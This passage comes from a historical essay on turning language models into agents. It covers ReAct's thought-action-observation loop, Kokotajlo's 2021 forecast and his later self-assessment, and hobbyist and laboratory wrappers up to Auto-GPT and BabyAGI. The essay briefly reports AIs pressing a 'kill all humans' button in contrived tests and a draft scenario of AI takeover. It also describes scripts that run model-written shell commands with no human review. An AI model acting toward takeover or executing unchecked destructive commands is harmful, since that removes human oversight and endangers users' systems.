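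Veedrac counted the original script as an agent because it has a goal and a routine for pursuing it. It fails the stricter test that an agent must use the result of each action to choose the next, because it collects all its ideas at the start and never gives the model the results of trying them. It would meet that test if some of the generated code passed its results to a new call, as happens in the extreme version. One reader asked why a model with no conception of itself would begin to coordinate with its copies. Veedrac answered that the wrapper's prompt could describe the whole system, its goal and its commands, and that a good predictor would continue such a text sensibly.

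The main objection in the comments was to the claim that agency is independent of the power to find good answers. A critic called this clearly false on any reasonable definitions, because carrying out a plan also takes thought. For example, a cook who finds halfway through a recipe that the oven is broken needs a new idea, which the original plan won't supply. Veedrac replied that the model in the story produces its actions one at a time, on demand. On this account, being able to suggest a good next action given what has happened so far is still different from being the agent that takes it. The critic admitted to not having read the post very carefully but stood by the objection.

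The reply fairly describes how a wrapper divides the work, but it assumes that the model can respond well when a step fails, which is the ability that matters most for the forecast. A model might write excellent plans and still lack this ability, especially if most of the instructions it has read describe what to do when everything goes right.

### The loop in ReAct

In *ReAct* (the name joins "reason" and "act"), Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested this ability with a much simpler design than Gao's. They mainly used PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, and did not train the full-size model further. Their prompts contained a few solved tasks, written out as thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is a remark about what to do next or what a result means. An action is a command, and an observation is the text the software returns after carrying it out.

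For questions about facts, there were three commands. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, "lookup" found the next sentence on the page containing a given phrase, and "finish" gave the answer. In outline, the program works like this:

```
window = worked examples + new question
repeat at most 7 times:
    text = model(window), cut off after one action
    window = window + text
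    if the action is finish[answer]:
        return answer
    observation = carry_out(action)
    window = window + observation
return no answer
```

In the worked examples an observation follows every action, so without the cut-off a text predictor would go on to write the observation itself. It would then reason from an invented Wikipedia article, much as GPT-3 might write "Email sent" when no email had gone out.

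Yao and colleagues also described the loop formally. At step t, the context is everything that has happened so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a an action. The agent's policy, π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each possible next action given that context. An ordinary agent chooses from a set of actions A. ReAct enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L contains any piece of language. Yao and colleagues call an action chosen from L a thought. A thought has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation, but it becomes part of the context and so affects later choices. The policy is the language model's ordinary next-token prediction, applied to a record of actions.

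One of the example questions Yao and colleagues use is whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after. They wrote the solution by hand for use in the prompt. Suppose instead that the question is new and the model produces the same steps.

| Call | In the window when the model runs | What the model adds | What the software appends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worked examples of other questions; the new question | A thought that it need only look up Milhouse; search[Milhouse] | The start of the article, which describes the character but not the origin of his name |
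| 2 | Everything from call 1, including the start of the article | A thought that the passage doesn't answer the question; lookup[named after] | A sentence saying that the name comes from President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous |
| 3 | Everything from calls 1 and 2, including the sentence about Nixon | A thought that the answer is Nixon; finish[Richard Nixon] | Nothing, because the loop ends |

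The model moves on to "lookup" in call 2 only because the window now contains the search and its result. If the software did not append the text from call 1, call 2 would start from the same prompt and the model would probably repeat the search. If the software saved the command but never ran it, the model would have only its own guess to read.

### How well ReAct worked in 2022

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on four sets of tasks. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. In FEVER, the program must decide whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house. Its tasks include examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp, and some take more than 50 steps. In WebShop, the program must buy a product that fits a given description, choosing from 1.18 million real products in a simulated shop.

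They deleted parts of the same worked examples to find out what each part contributed. One comparison kept only the actions. Another, used for the Wikipedia tasks, kept only the thoughts, so the model reasoned from what it had learned in training. The table also gives results for systems trained specifically for each task. All figures are percentages of tasks completed or answered correctly, and the ALFWorld figures are for the best of several trials.

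| Test | Thoughts only | Actions only | ReAct | Specially trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 | 67.5 |
| FEVER | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 89.5 |
| ALFWorld | – | 45 | 71 | 37 |
| WebShop | – | 30.1 | 40.0 | 29.1 |

On the Wikipedia tasks, the loop made little difference. ReAct did slightly worse than thoughts alone on HotpotQA, and both scored far below the specialist. The best HotpotQA score from prompting, 35.1%, came from combining ReAct with thoughts alone. If ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the software had the model reason through the question 21 times without Wikipedia and took the most common answer.

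The methods differed more in how they failed than in their scores. Yao and colleagues examined 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from each method by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with thoughts alone and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors, including repeating the same thoughts and actions, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% with thoughts alone. In another 23% of ReAct's failures, the search returned nothing useful.

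The game and the shop offer better evidence that a predictor can act, because a model can't move an object around a house by answering from memory. ReAct finished about 95 of the 134 test games, compared with 60 for actions alone. The specialist had learned from about 100,000 expert demonstrations of each type of task, while ReAct had two demonstrations in its prompt. ReAct's 34-point lead over the specialist is flattering because it compares the best of ReAct's six sets of prompts with the best of the specialist's eight trials. ReAct averaged 57%, and its worst set reached 48%. In the shop, ReAct was well below human experts, who succeeded 59.6% of the time.

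The content of the thoughts seemed to matter too. When Yao and colleagues restricted them to stating the goal and the current sub-goal, the best ALFWorld score fell to 53%. This version often failed to judge correctly when a sub-goal was complete, which is the ability Veedrac's critic had in mind.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed this explanation. Its experiments traced ReAct's performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the solved examples and the new task, rather than to mixing thoughts with actions or to the content of the thoughts. Trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could affect the results. Yao and colleagues had indeed given the model solved games of the same type as the one it was about to play. The criticism does not challenge the scores, but it suggests they show only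 that the model could act on feedback in a familiar kind of task. That is weaker evidence that a wrapper could make the model do whatever a customer wanted.

The results also depended on the size of the model. With the 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods on HotpotQA, which fits Gao's view that his design would have to wait for larger models. After further training on 3,000 successful examples, ReAct became the best of the four, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompting method used with the 62-billion-parameter model. The full-size PaLM results showed that a predictor could run as an agent without further training, but the results from the smaller versions suggested that training might be the better way to make a good agent. GPT-3 did even better than PaLM in the game, completing 78.4% of the tasks,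 but Yao and colleagues used a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, so it was no longer purely a next-token predictor.

### What ReAct kept from Gao's design

ReAct kept the loop and the commands, simplified the memory and dropped the tree search.

| Part | Gao's design | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action | The software compares many imagined sequences | The model writes one action, usually after a thought |
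| Learning what an action does | The model predicts the result before acting | The software tries it and returns the real result |
| Dividing up the goal | The model splits the chosen action into sub-goals | The model names sub-goals in its thoughts |
| Memory | A summary that the model rewrites and prunes | The full record, up to the limit of the window |
| Acting | Code, shell commands or key presses | A short list of commands for each task |

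Dropping the search removed the part of the design that depended most on GPT-3's weakest skill. Gao's agent has to predict the results of several actions in a row, and each wrong prediction makes the later ones unreliable. ReAct needs only a reasonable next step, because the observation after each action corrects mistaken assumptions. It also makes far fewer calls to the model, about seven for seven rounds of the loop, against 900 for a single decision in the earlier example.

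This works well when mistakes do little harm. An unhelpful Wikipedia search wastes one step, and a shopper can return to the search page before buying. It works badly when an action is hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In those cases, an agent that predicts the result before acting has an advantage, provided its predictions are good. Yao and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting the model to Wikipedia, which it couldn't edit, and a simulated shop, where it couldn't spend real money. They warned that connecting a language model to more of the web could lead it to take harmful actions.

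ReAct also has no number to maximise. Gao's software counts imagined paperclips and always ranks a higher count above a lower one, whereas ReAct's goal is a sentence in the prompt and the program stops when the model writes "finish". ReAct is therefore closer to Drexler's bounded services than to the open-ended agent he argued against. However, Gao's search would have produced scores and ranked alternatives, as Karnofsky wanted from a tool, while ReAct shows a person only the action it has chosen and a written reason for it. That reason can still be useful. In one failed ALFWorld game, Yao and colleagues deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the model then completed the task.

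The simplified memory was the part most likely to need replacing. Keeping a full record avoids errors from bad summaries, but the record grows with every step, and the worked examples take up space as well. Yao and colleagues noted that complex tasks with many possible actions need more examples, which can easily exceed the context window. ReAct could handle seven-step questions without summarising or pruning, but both would matter again once people wanted agents to work for hours. The basic cycle of thoughts, actions and observations lasted longer, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), on language models in 3D printing, still describes it as a general method.

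## What was forecast between 2020 and 2022, and by whom

Leo Gao's design showed how a text predictor could act as an agent, but he did not say when people would build such agents or whether anyone would pay for them. Other writers of the period touched on these questions, usually in a paragraph or a passing remark. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote about them at much greater length in "What 2026 Looks Like" (August 2021), a story about the next five years of AI in which wrapped language models disappoint their users for several years before they become a business.

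### Early reactions to GPT-3

Shortly after GPT-3's release, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that it might be "an engine that can be used under the hood to drive many agents". The model itself did not look much like an agent to him, because it seemed to have no goals beyond completing text. He was trying to work out what kind of thing GPT-3 was, and his remark was not a forecast of what people would build around it.

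Gao went further in August 2020 by specifying the parts and how they would fit together, though he doubted that GPT-3 was good enough to make them work.

"Developmental Stages of GPTs", a post from July 2020, predicted that planning would come from scale alone. A developer who wanted a model that could plan would train a larger one, without adding a search procedure or a file of notes. This is compatible with Gao's forecast, which also relied on larger models. Comparing a small model with a large one, both without wrappers, would test the post's prediction, whereas testing Gao's idea requires comparing the same model with and without a wrapper, which is roughly what Yao and colleagues did when they removed parts of ReAct. Scale also can't supply everything an agent needs, because even a perfect planner only outputs a plan, and other software has to carry it out.

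GPT-3 also changed Gwern Branwen's mind about a related danger, that a capable tool would do dangerous planning of its own. He described this change in a later note to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, explaining that imitation is a form of reinforcement learning, the "batch" form, in which a system learns only from a stored record of behaviour. People with aims wrote most of the text GPT-3 learned from, so a model that predicts such text well must often predict what a person with a given aim would do next. Gwern's example of the same principle was Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that chooses actions by predicting the next item in a record of actions and rewards.

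The planning he had in mind happens inside the model and doesn't require users to build anything, so he was not predicting wrappers. But his observation makes wrappers look easier to build. If a model can already write down what an agent would do next, the software around it only has to carry out that step and return the result.

### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

When he wrote the story, Kokotajlo was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that wanted a collection of such stories for its strategy discussions. He later worked at OpenAI and became the lead author of *AI 2027*, a better-known forecast of the same kind. For the earlier story, he wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and so on to 2026. He originally gave the result the alternative title "Daniel's median future". He expected the real world to diverge from it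 quickly, and admitted that he had sometimes kept an implausible event because he could think of nothing more plausible.

In Kokotajlo's story, the first wrappers appear in 2022. He called them bureaucracies, meaning programs that combine many prompted calls to a model into one larger system. People in the story dream of an assistant that can use the internet for them. If a user asked for a USB stick, it would search, perhaps compare prices and reviews, and buy one. A small bureaucracy would handle this "smart buyer" skill, and a larger one would listen to the user's request and start the right skill. Another skill would build a personal website, "the sort that professors have", from the user's own files. None of this is very useful yet in the story's 2022.

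Kokotajlo mentioned that, besides bringing in revenue, a working assistant app would produce a lot of data that its owner could use to train better models. This partly addresses a weakness in applying Gwern's argument to wrapped predictors, which is that a finished model can't choose its own training data. A company that sells an agent can record what the agent does and train the next model on those records.

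In the story, excitement is at its height by 2023 and investors are pouring money into startups. Most of the new apps don't work, but the few that do are enough to motivate the rest. Revenue is already high enough to repay the cost of training a model within a year or so. This revenue comes before agents are useful, since people pay for chatbots largely because they are fun to talk to.

Some of the failed apps begin to work in 2024, but the excitement fades. The high hopes of the previous two years have not come true, and chatbots have already won over most of the people who enjoy them. People have also come to picture the typical fan as a naive loner who thinks the chatbot is conscious.

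In Kokotajlo's forecast, the models of 2024 are still not very agentic internally. He compared a single run through the network to a snap judgment, which draws on a great deal of experience but involves no reasoning. Some bureaucracies try to work around this by having the model write notes to itself for use in later runs, much like the thoughts in ReAct. Even with further training, the model is easily distracted, and its notes drift in some silly direction and end in gibberish. Impressive demonstrations are easy to produce, but for most tasks it is still impossible to get acceptable results every time.

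Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" forecast that by 2025 researchers would lose interest in making models bigger. They would instead run models for longer before taking an answer, using "bureaucracies" made of many linked model calls. They would also stop relying on prompts alone. They would combine a large pretrained model with other trained components, then use reinforcement learning to train the whole system to perform tasks. This method would first succeed at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. The developers would have the system play large numbers of people online so that it didn't just learn to beat other programs.

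In the story, the same technique produces useful assistants in 2026. They play video games with their owners, chat about the game, and do "various serious economic tasks". Users ask them to order toothpaste and an air purifier. Everything that people in 2021 had dreamed of doing with GPT-3 now works, and it required only bigger and more advanced models. The new products make some companies rich and cost some workers their jobs, but they do not speed up world economic growth.

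Kokotajlo's story contains all four parts of the forecast, but it supports some much more than others. He was most confident about the economics, since the companies and investors in his story keep pursuing assistants through several years of failure. He leaned towards thinking that a predictor cannot run well enough as an agent. In the story, the wrapped models of 2022 to 2024 rely on prompting and some fine-tuning, and mostly fail. The ones that succeed have had reinforcement learning on whole tasks, so they are no longer just predictors.

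He hardly argued that someone would build agents whatever the risks, because nobody in the story seriously tries to stop them. Governments pass regulations, but these target propaganda. Researchers find that some AIs will press a "kill all humans" button in contrived tests, but the public is not alarmed, because other contrived tests produce the opposite behaviour. This forecast about how people respond to warnings doesn't depend on greed, since a company can continue without ignoring the evidence if every alarming result comes with a reassuring one.

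The story ends with agents having only a modest effect. Assistants make a lot of money but add too little to the economy to show up in the growth figures. Kokotajlo later explained that he had stopped there partly by accident. In his unfinished draft for 2027, AI systems took over the world, and he published the earlier years first because he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write. He suspected that readers who found the story about right, but thought AI was decades from such a point, hadn't noticed where it was heading.

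### A half-hour list, and how the forecasts compare

One reader responded to the story with a year-by-year list of predictions, written in half an hour and not meant to be taken too seriously. The reader predicted that research models would begin using browsers, terminals and the mathematics program Mathematica in 2022. This was a clear prediction of wrapping, and ReAct's search command was a simple example of it that year.

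The reader expected that in 2023 large pretrained models would become distinctly useful for making series of decisions in interactive environments. They would displace earlier research on reinforcement learning much as BERT, a Google language model from 2018, had displaced most earlier work on language. Kokotajlo expected the two traditions to merge two years later and thought merging them would be the hard part. The list ends in 2026 with AI systems so good at using hacking tools that cyberattacks become frequent and severe enough to destabilise the world. Agents would then matter because of the harm they do, whether or not anybody finds them profitable.

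The table lists these statements alongside Gao's and Veedrac's and refers to the four claims by number: (1) a predictor can run as an agent, (2) agency is advantageous, (3) someone will build agents whatever the risks, and (4) they will work well enough to matter.

| Date | Writer | What the writer expected | Claims | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Chalmers | GPT-3 might be an engine for many agents | 1 | A suggestion |
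| July 2020 | Writer of "Developmental Stages of GPTs" | Planning would come from scale alone | None directly | No forecast about wrappers |
| August 2020 | Gao | Search, notes and commands could turn a larger model into an agent | 1, and 4 if larger models predict well enough | A thought experiment with some real chance of success |
| August 2021 | Kokotajlo | Wrapped models would mostly fail until about 2025, then become useful through reinforcement learning | All four, but 1 only weakly | A best guess, with a year for each step |
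| 2021 | Reader of Kokotajlo's story | Models would use browsers and terminals in 2022 and be expert hackers by 2026 | 1 and 4 | Quick guesses, with years |
| 2022 | Veedrac | A predictor could write its own wrapper, and a user could run it without meaning to build an agent | 1, and part of 3 | A possibility, told as fiction |

Only two of these writers gave checkable dates. They also offer little argument for the claim that agency is advantageous. The firmest statement of that claim was still Gwern's essay, in which he wrote that "the pressure will always be there". This is a strong claim about what people want, but it does not indicate when they will get it.

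### Kokotajlo's grading of his own forecast

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the story with Kokotajlo for the magazine *Asterisk*. Kokotajlo said that reality had been closer to it than even he expected. He thought he had correctly predicted the move from models that predict text to ones that generate it for users, then to chain of thought (the later name for a model's notes to itself), and then to agents. He also thought he had been roughly right about the timing of each. He worked out the order by asking what the obvious next step would be once a given technology existed, and thought he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

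Kokotajlo said his bureaucracies were what developers now call agent frameworks, in which one agent calls another and a third may review the work. He was also pleased with his forecast that useful assistants would arrive in 2026, telling Collier, "This is the year of the AI assistant."

His main mistake about agents concerned how they would be trained. He had expected developers to apply the game-playing methods of the 2010s to language models, with actual games as the training material. He called this "totally wrong". Developers did combine reinforcement learning with language models, but they built training environments out of mathematics, coding and web research problems.

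Skill at Diplomacy turned out to be a poor indicator of progress toward general assistants. Meta's Cicero played the game well in 2022, three years earlier than in the story, but its developers had built it specially for Diplomacy, and it did not lead to such assistants. Kokotajlo also recalled that Cicero matched human players only when they didn't know they were facing an AI, and that its developers feared people who knew would talk it into giving up its resources.

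The gaming companions failed for a commercial reason. Most video games are visual and many run in real time, so a model has to process an enormous number of tokens to follow one, which is very expensive. Kokotajlo doubted that the ability to play *Minecraft* with customers would bring OpenAI much extra revenue, and said he should have done more rough arithmetic about the business side. The argument that agents are profitable needs the same correction, since customers may like an agent but not enough to pay what it costs to run.

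Some of his other errors had little to do with agents. He had expected AI-made propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into hostile territories, and conceded that he had basically missed. He overestimated how quickly companies would build new chip factories. He also predicted no substantially bigger models in 2024, but developers did train some. His figure for that year's largest training run, 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, did match the research group Epoch AI's central estimate from June 2024. He thought he had been slightly too cautious about the spread of chatbots, because the story has hundreds of millions of regular users in 2026 and he put the real number in the billions.

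Kokotajlo was lenient in one place when he assessed his own forecasts. He told Collier that he had predicted good agents for 2025, with their own computers, able to browse the internet and run continuously for long periods. In his story, 2025 brings longer-running bureaucracies and a Diplomacy champion, but assistants that do serious work arrive only in 2026. If capable agents did appear in 2025, his forecast was about a year late, which is a small error for a forecast made in 2021. A harder problem is that there is no agreed test for "various serious economic tasks". Kokotajlo conceded that his predictions about chips were too vague to assess properly, and the same is true of his predictions about assistants.

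It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to Kokotajlo alone. Collier was impressed that he had foreseen large revenues for 2023 when few others did. But Kokotajlo has recalled that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic told him at the time that his story seemed about right. People who worked on the models apparently found the path from text predictor to assistant fairly natural. Kokotajlo was unusual in writing it out with dates, which let others check it against events.

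### The dispute of 2023

By 2023, chatbots were in wide use, the first agents were struggling, and LessWrong readers were already arguing about whether the forecast had come true. In *AGI isn't just a technology*, a forum writer agreed with Gwern that people would turn AI into agents because agents can do things. The writer also gave a different kind of reason. Setting subgoals makes problems easier, because a system can then work backwards from its goal or divide a large problem into smaller ones. The writer thought this would be useful in many types of AI, as it is for people.

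One commenter had followed the debate since Karnofsky began it and had almost accepted the argument for agents, but was stopped by language models' "very surprising lack of agency". The commenter said that the models had become much more intelligent without becoming more agentic to match, and that no alignment theorist had predicted this. The commenter thought the theorists' warnings would deserve more trust if their theories made better predictions.

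A reply rejected this completely, saying that language models show "an enormous amount of agency". It relied partly on the argument in Gwern's note that models learn by copying the behaviour of agents, the people who wrote the text, and so produce plans even when nobody asks for one. It also cited what people had done with the models. Somebody had connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of its release in June 2020. Google's conversational model LaMDA had gained access to the live internet, and investors had funded Adept, a startup that aimed to turn such models into agents. OpenAI had since added hundreds of plugins that let its models run code, browse web pages and make phone calls. The reply concluded that all this had happened "exactly as predicted".

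The commenter answered, "Maybe we understand agency differently," and said that a language model will use tools if someone provides them but has no noticeable drive to change the world to its liking. Such models, the commenter wrote, "react to stimuli, then go silent again".

This diagnosis was right, because the three writers meant different things by agency. The reply's writer meant the ability to act towards a goal, and took as evidence what models did once people had connected them to other software. The commenter meant having a goal that persists when nobody is asking for anything. The forum writer who started the discussion described a spectrum, with a saw near one end, then a chess program and a language model, and a human being at the other. In that account, full agency meant pursuing goals and choosing one's own subgoals. A wrapped model that books a flight on request has agency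 by the first meaning but not by the second. By the third, the answer depends on how much of the plan it makes for itself.

Both sides also overstated the historical record. The gap the commenter described between intelligence and agency is close to what Karnofsky predicted in 2012, when he argued that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that the huge models of 2024 would not be very agentic internally. The complaint is fairer if it applies only to theorists who assumed that any very capable AI would have goals of its own. The reply's claim of "exactly as predicted" fits the economic half of Gwern's essay better than the rest. He had expected agents trained by reinforcement learning to replace tools, while most of the reply's examples were of people attaching tools to text predictors. Those examples showed that people were eager to build agents, but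 gave much less evidence about whether the agents worked.

*AGI isn't just a technology* drew the objection that believers in agents had not revised their theories after a surprise. Its writer replied that they had never ruled out progress by other means and had predicted only that people would add agency to whatever progress occurred. In the near term, the writer said, the benefit of adding it might be huge, or so small that hardly anyone used it. This defence is consistent, but if a tiny benefit and a huge one both count as success, and the same argument applies to every later model, then no result in a given year can count against the forecast. Kokotajlo made a more useful forecast by naming the years that would be disappointing.

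In a second discussion that year, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one participant thought Karnofsky deserved credit for more or less foreseeing generative AI so early, but that Gwern's prediction seemed to be proving more accurate, because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could for the money. Another participant imagined a robot run by a language model and told to fill a cauldron. It would probably do so with reasonable common sense, without flooding the room, and stop if asked. The writer of the "exactly as predicted" reply would call this robot an agent, while the commenter who saw no sign of drive would call it a tool. Like the robot, Kokotajlo's smart buyer only had to act on request, buying the USB stick when its owner asked, so language models' inactivity between requests was not evidence against his forecast.

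## Who built the wrappers

Hobbyists had begun wrapping GPT-3 before Kokotajlo published his story in August 2021. AI laboratories and start-ups followed, and by the spring of 2023 anyone who could follow the installation instructions could run an agent at home. Some of these builders wanted to sell something, but many were curious. Their motives bear on the claim that someone would build agents whatever the risks, because people who build agents for fun don't need customers to keep going, as companies usually do.

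### GPT-3 at the command line

The earliest reported wrapper, a June 2020 command-line experiment that attempted to make GPT-3 act autonomously, is also the most poorly documented. The story rests on one writer's recollection three years later, in the "exactly as predicted" reply, which names no person or program.

Sources from 2020 support a weaker version of this claim. OpenAI opened its service to a limited group of testers on 11 June. A week later, Towards Data Science's *The Way you Write Code Is About to Change* began with plain-English requests and the shell commands that fulfil them, such as "pwd" for the name of the current folder. *OpenAI's GPT-3*, from the newsletter Dynamically Typed, listed turning English into terminal commands among the tasks the model could do from examples alone. So GPT-3 could write commands almost from the start, but neither source describes software that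 ran them unsupervised.

*OpenAI natural language shell example*, an undated script that RA80533 posted on GitHub, shows how little code it took to connect GPT-3 to a shell. Its prompt contains six English requests, each followed by the right command. The script adds the user's request, GPT-3 continues the pattern with a command, and the script asks whether to run it, with "yes" as the default answer. The script keeps the request and the command in the prompt for next time, but not the command's output. If a file is missing, for example, GPT-3 never receives the error message and so cannot try something else.

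Other hobbyists relaxed these limits. In April 2021, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, *~> how about a nice game of chess* (2021), announced a similar program for Linux with an option named "live-dangerously". The announcement stated that it was not an attempt to convince readers that letting an AI model choose their commands was a good idea. *Ask a computer! A toy powered by GPT-3 and reckless abandon* (2022) describes a program that answers questions about the user's own computer. GPT-3 writes a command that should find the relevant information, the program runs whatever command GPT-3 returns, and GPT-3 then answers the question from the output. The program's author called running these commands "completely reckless" and told readers not to use the program.

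After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, another hobby project, *Giving ChatGPT access to a real terminal..?*, gave the model the output and any error messages from each set of commands, so that it could respond with new commands. One sample request was to build a small web application "unattended" and report at the end.

| Program | Who approves a command | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenAI natural language shell example* | The user, with "yes" as the default | To the user only |
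| *Ask a computer!* | Nobody | To the model once, for the final answer |
| *Giving ChatGPT access to a real terminal..?* | The user, who can accept, skip or deny it | To the model after each set of commands |

Only the last of these is an agent in the sense that it uses each result to choose its next action. But *Ask a computer!* is arguably the most dangerous, because nobody checks its commands before they run and one bad command can erase a disk. In Karnofsky's account, operators would drop human review only after experience had justified it, but this hobbyist dropped it without waiting for that experience.

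### Shopping with a browser

Two months before Kokotajlo described his "smart buyer", Sharif Shameem (2021) gave GPT-3 control of Chrome and the objective "please buy me Airpods". It reached the product page on Walmart's website but got sidetracked there by the privacy policy.

Shameem did not train the model further. His prompts contained the objective, a few worked examples, a list of possible actions such as clicking on an element, and a simplified version of the page's code. Even the simplified code was far too long for GPT-3's context window, so he cut it into pieces and gave each piece to a separate call to the model, which proposed an action. Further calls compared the proposals and picked one, a process he likened to a tournament bracket.

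If a page fills 16 pieces and each comparison involves two proposals, the software makes 31 calls: 16 to get the proposals and 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 to choose among them. If calls in the same round run at once, the user waits for only five rounds. A page twice as long needs 63 calls but only one more round. Shameem was therefore right that the waiting time grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the page's length, and that the method could in principle handle a page of any size. But the bill grows in proportion to the length, and each piece's proposal comes from a call that doesn't include the rest of the page.

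Nat Friedman (2022), a former chief executive of GitHub, built something similar in September 2022, inspired by Shameem's experiment and the work of the start-up Adept. He spent a couple of days on it and called it a toy that was "pretty neat" but also "quite flakey". The hardest part was turning a web page into text short enough for a single prompt, and he hired a freelancer to help with that. He published the code as *Drive a browser with GPT-3*, with a list of possible improvements that included a better prompt, several browser tabs and a way to record human feedback.

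One person who tried it reported that Walmart's website identified the program as a bot and blocked it after about five seconds. The same person was already wondering how to make the program's actions look more human. The forecasts had discussed whether a model could act and whether its user would want it to, but they had said little about whether website owners, who may prefer human customers, would allow it.

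### Codex and WebGPT

OpenAI also gave developers the means to build wrappers. On 10 August 2021, it invited businesses and developers to use an improved version of Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that it had also trained on billions of lines of source code, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Codex turns written language into computer code* (2021). OpenAI explained that GPT-3 mainly wrote natural language and so could affect the world only through its readers, whereas code from Codex could operate other software. Developers could also use Codex simply as a tool to help them write programs.

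OpenAI built a complete loop of its own that December. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the software gives the model a written summary that includes the question and the visible part of the current page. The model must reply with one command. It can search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. The software carries out the command and calls the model again with a new summary, which is the model's only memory of the earlier steps. In the tests, the model could browse for up to 100 actions and then wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

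Nakano and colleagues thought that a model trained only on ordinary text couldn't use their browser, because it wouldn't know the format of the commands. Shameem's prompts had already got round a similar problem by listing the possible actions. But Nakano and colleagues also wanted good answers, and for that they trained the model on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. They then collected some 21,500 comparisons in which people judged which of two answers was better, and used most of them to train a second model to score answers. If answers A and B receive scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a person prefers A is

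P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

The best system attempted each question 64 times and kept the highest-scoring answer. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on Reddit 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, the method that Kokotajlo expected to make agents useful, but it helped less. When the alternative was the model that only imitated demonstrations, people preferred the reinforcement-trained model 58% of the time and the 64-attempt method 68% of the time.

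One explanation they offered is that the web is unpredictable, so it helps to visit many sites and judge afterwards which visit went best. This resembles Gao's search through sequences of actions, except that the actions are actually carried out. It is possible because reading a page changes almost nothing, whereas a smart buyer could not place 64 orders and keep only the best one.

WebGPT acts as an agent while it browses, but it gives its users only advice. OpenAI said it built WebGPT to improve accuracy, because GPT-3 tended to invent facts when a question needed obscure knowledge. This fits Gwern's argument, in the half of the essay about intelligence, that a system answers better when it chooses what to read. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, which was better than plain GPT-3 but worse than people. Part of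 the gain may come from WebGPT's extra training rather than its browsing.

OpenAI also warned that readers might trust a wrong answer more because it had citations. It saw another risk in giving the model access to the live web during training. The model could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, but OpenAI acknowledged that even this "can have side-effects". Following a link should only fetch a page, yet on badly designed websites it can log a user out or delete a file. OpenAI judged from its experience with GPT-3 that the model was nowhere near capable enough to exploit such effects dangerously. It added that the risk would increase with capability and that it was working on internal safeguards.

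This is better evidence about restraint than the hobbyists' jokes, because OpenAI, a leading laboratory, had identified the danger in writing and then built the agent. But it had also limited the agent's actions and given a plausible reason to think the present risk was small. So this shows that OpenAI would build an agent it considered safe enough, but not that it would build one whatever the risks.

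### Start-ups, a toolkit and plugins

Adept, the start-up that impressed Friedman, made agents its whole business. In 2022 it demonstrated ACT-1, a model trained to operate ordinary software through a web browser in response to requests in plain English. Adept thus shared Kokotajlo's aim, but it trained a model to act rather than simply wrapping a finished text predictor.

Other developers wanted to use the models that already existed. LangChain, an open-source library that appeared in autumn 2022, gave them ready-made code, including code to link one model call to the next, save a conversation and connect a model to other programs. Developers who wanted an agent no longer had to write the loop from scratch, and they could more easily replace one model with another while keeping the rest of the wrapper.

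In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT, its main consumer product, use outside services. A company supplied a description of what its service did and how to call it. During a conversation, the model could then decide to send the service a request, and the software returned the result as text. OpenAI also provided its own plugins for browsing the web and running code. The philosopher Seth Lazar wrote in *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) that Microsoft's Bing reportedly had around 100 internal plugins.

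Lazar called the ability of language models to use software tools, with some fine-tuning, their "most exciting unanticipated capability". Gao and Kokotajlo had both anticipated it, Gao in some detail. But they were writing for small audiences, and Lazar's remark suggests that little of the forecast had reached academics outside those audiences.

With plugins, OpenAI's own ChatGPT became something between a tool and an agent. It acted only when a user sent a message, but within that exchange it could take an action, read the result and act again. Lazar therefore called ChatGPT a "rudimentary" agent, and counted as stronger cases only systems that take long sequences of actions without direct supervision.

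### How Auto-GPT and BabyAGI worked

Two free programs released in spring 2023 were meant to provide those long sequences. The game developer Toran Bruce Richards made Auto-GPT, and the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima made BabyAGI. In both, the user states a goal in English and the software keeps calling a model, typically OpenAI's GPT-4, without waiting for a new message each time. Seth Herd (2023), an AI alignment researcher, described in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* how the model in such programs breaks the goal into smaller tasks, works on them, decides which to do next and checks its progress.

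BabyAGI is the simpler of the two. In outline, it runs like this:

```
tasks = [first task]
repeat:
    task = take the first item from tasks
    notes = find saved results related to task
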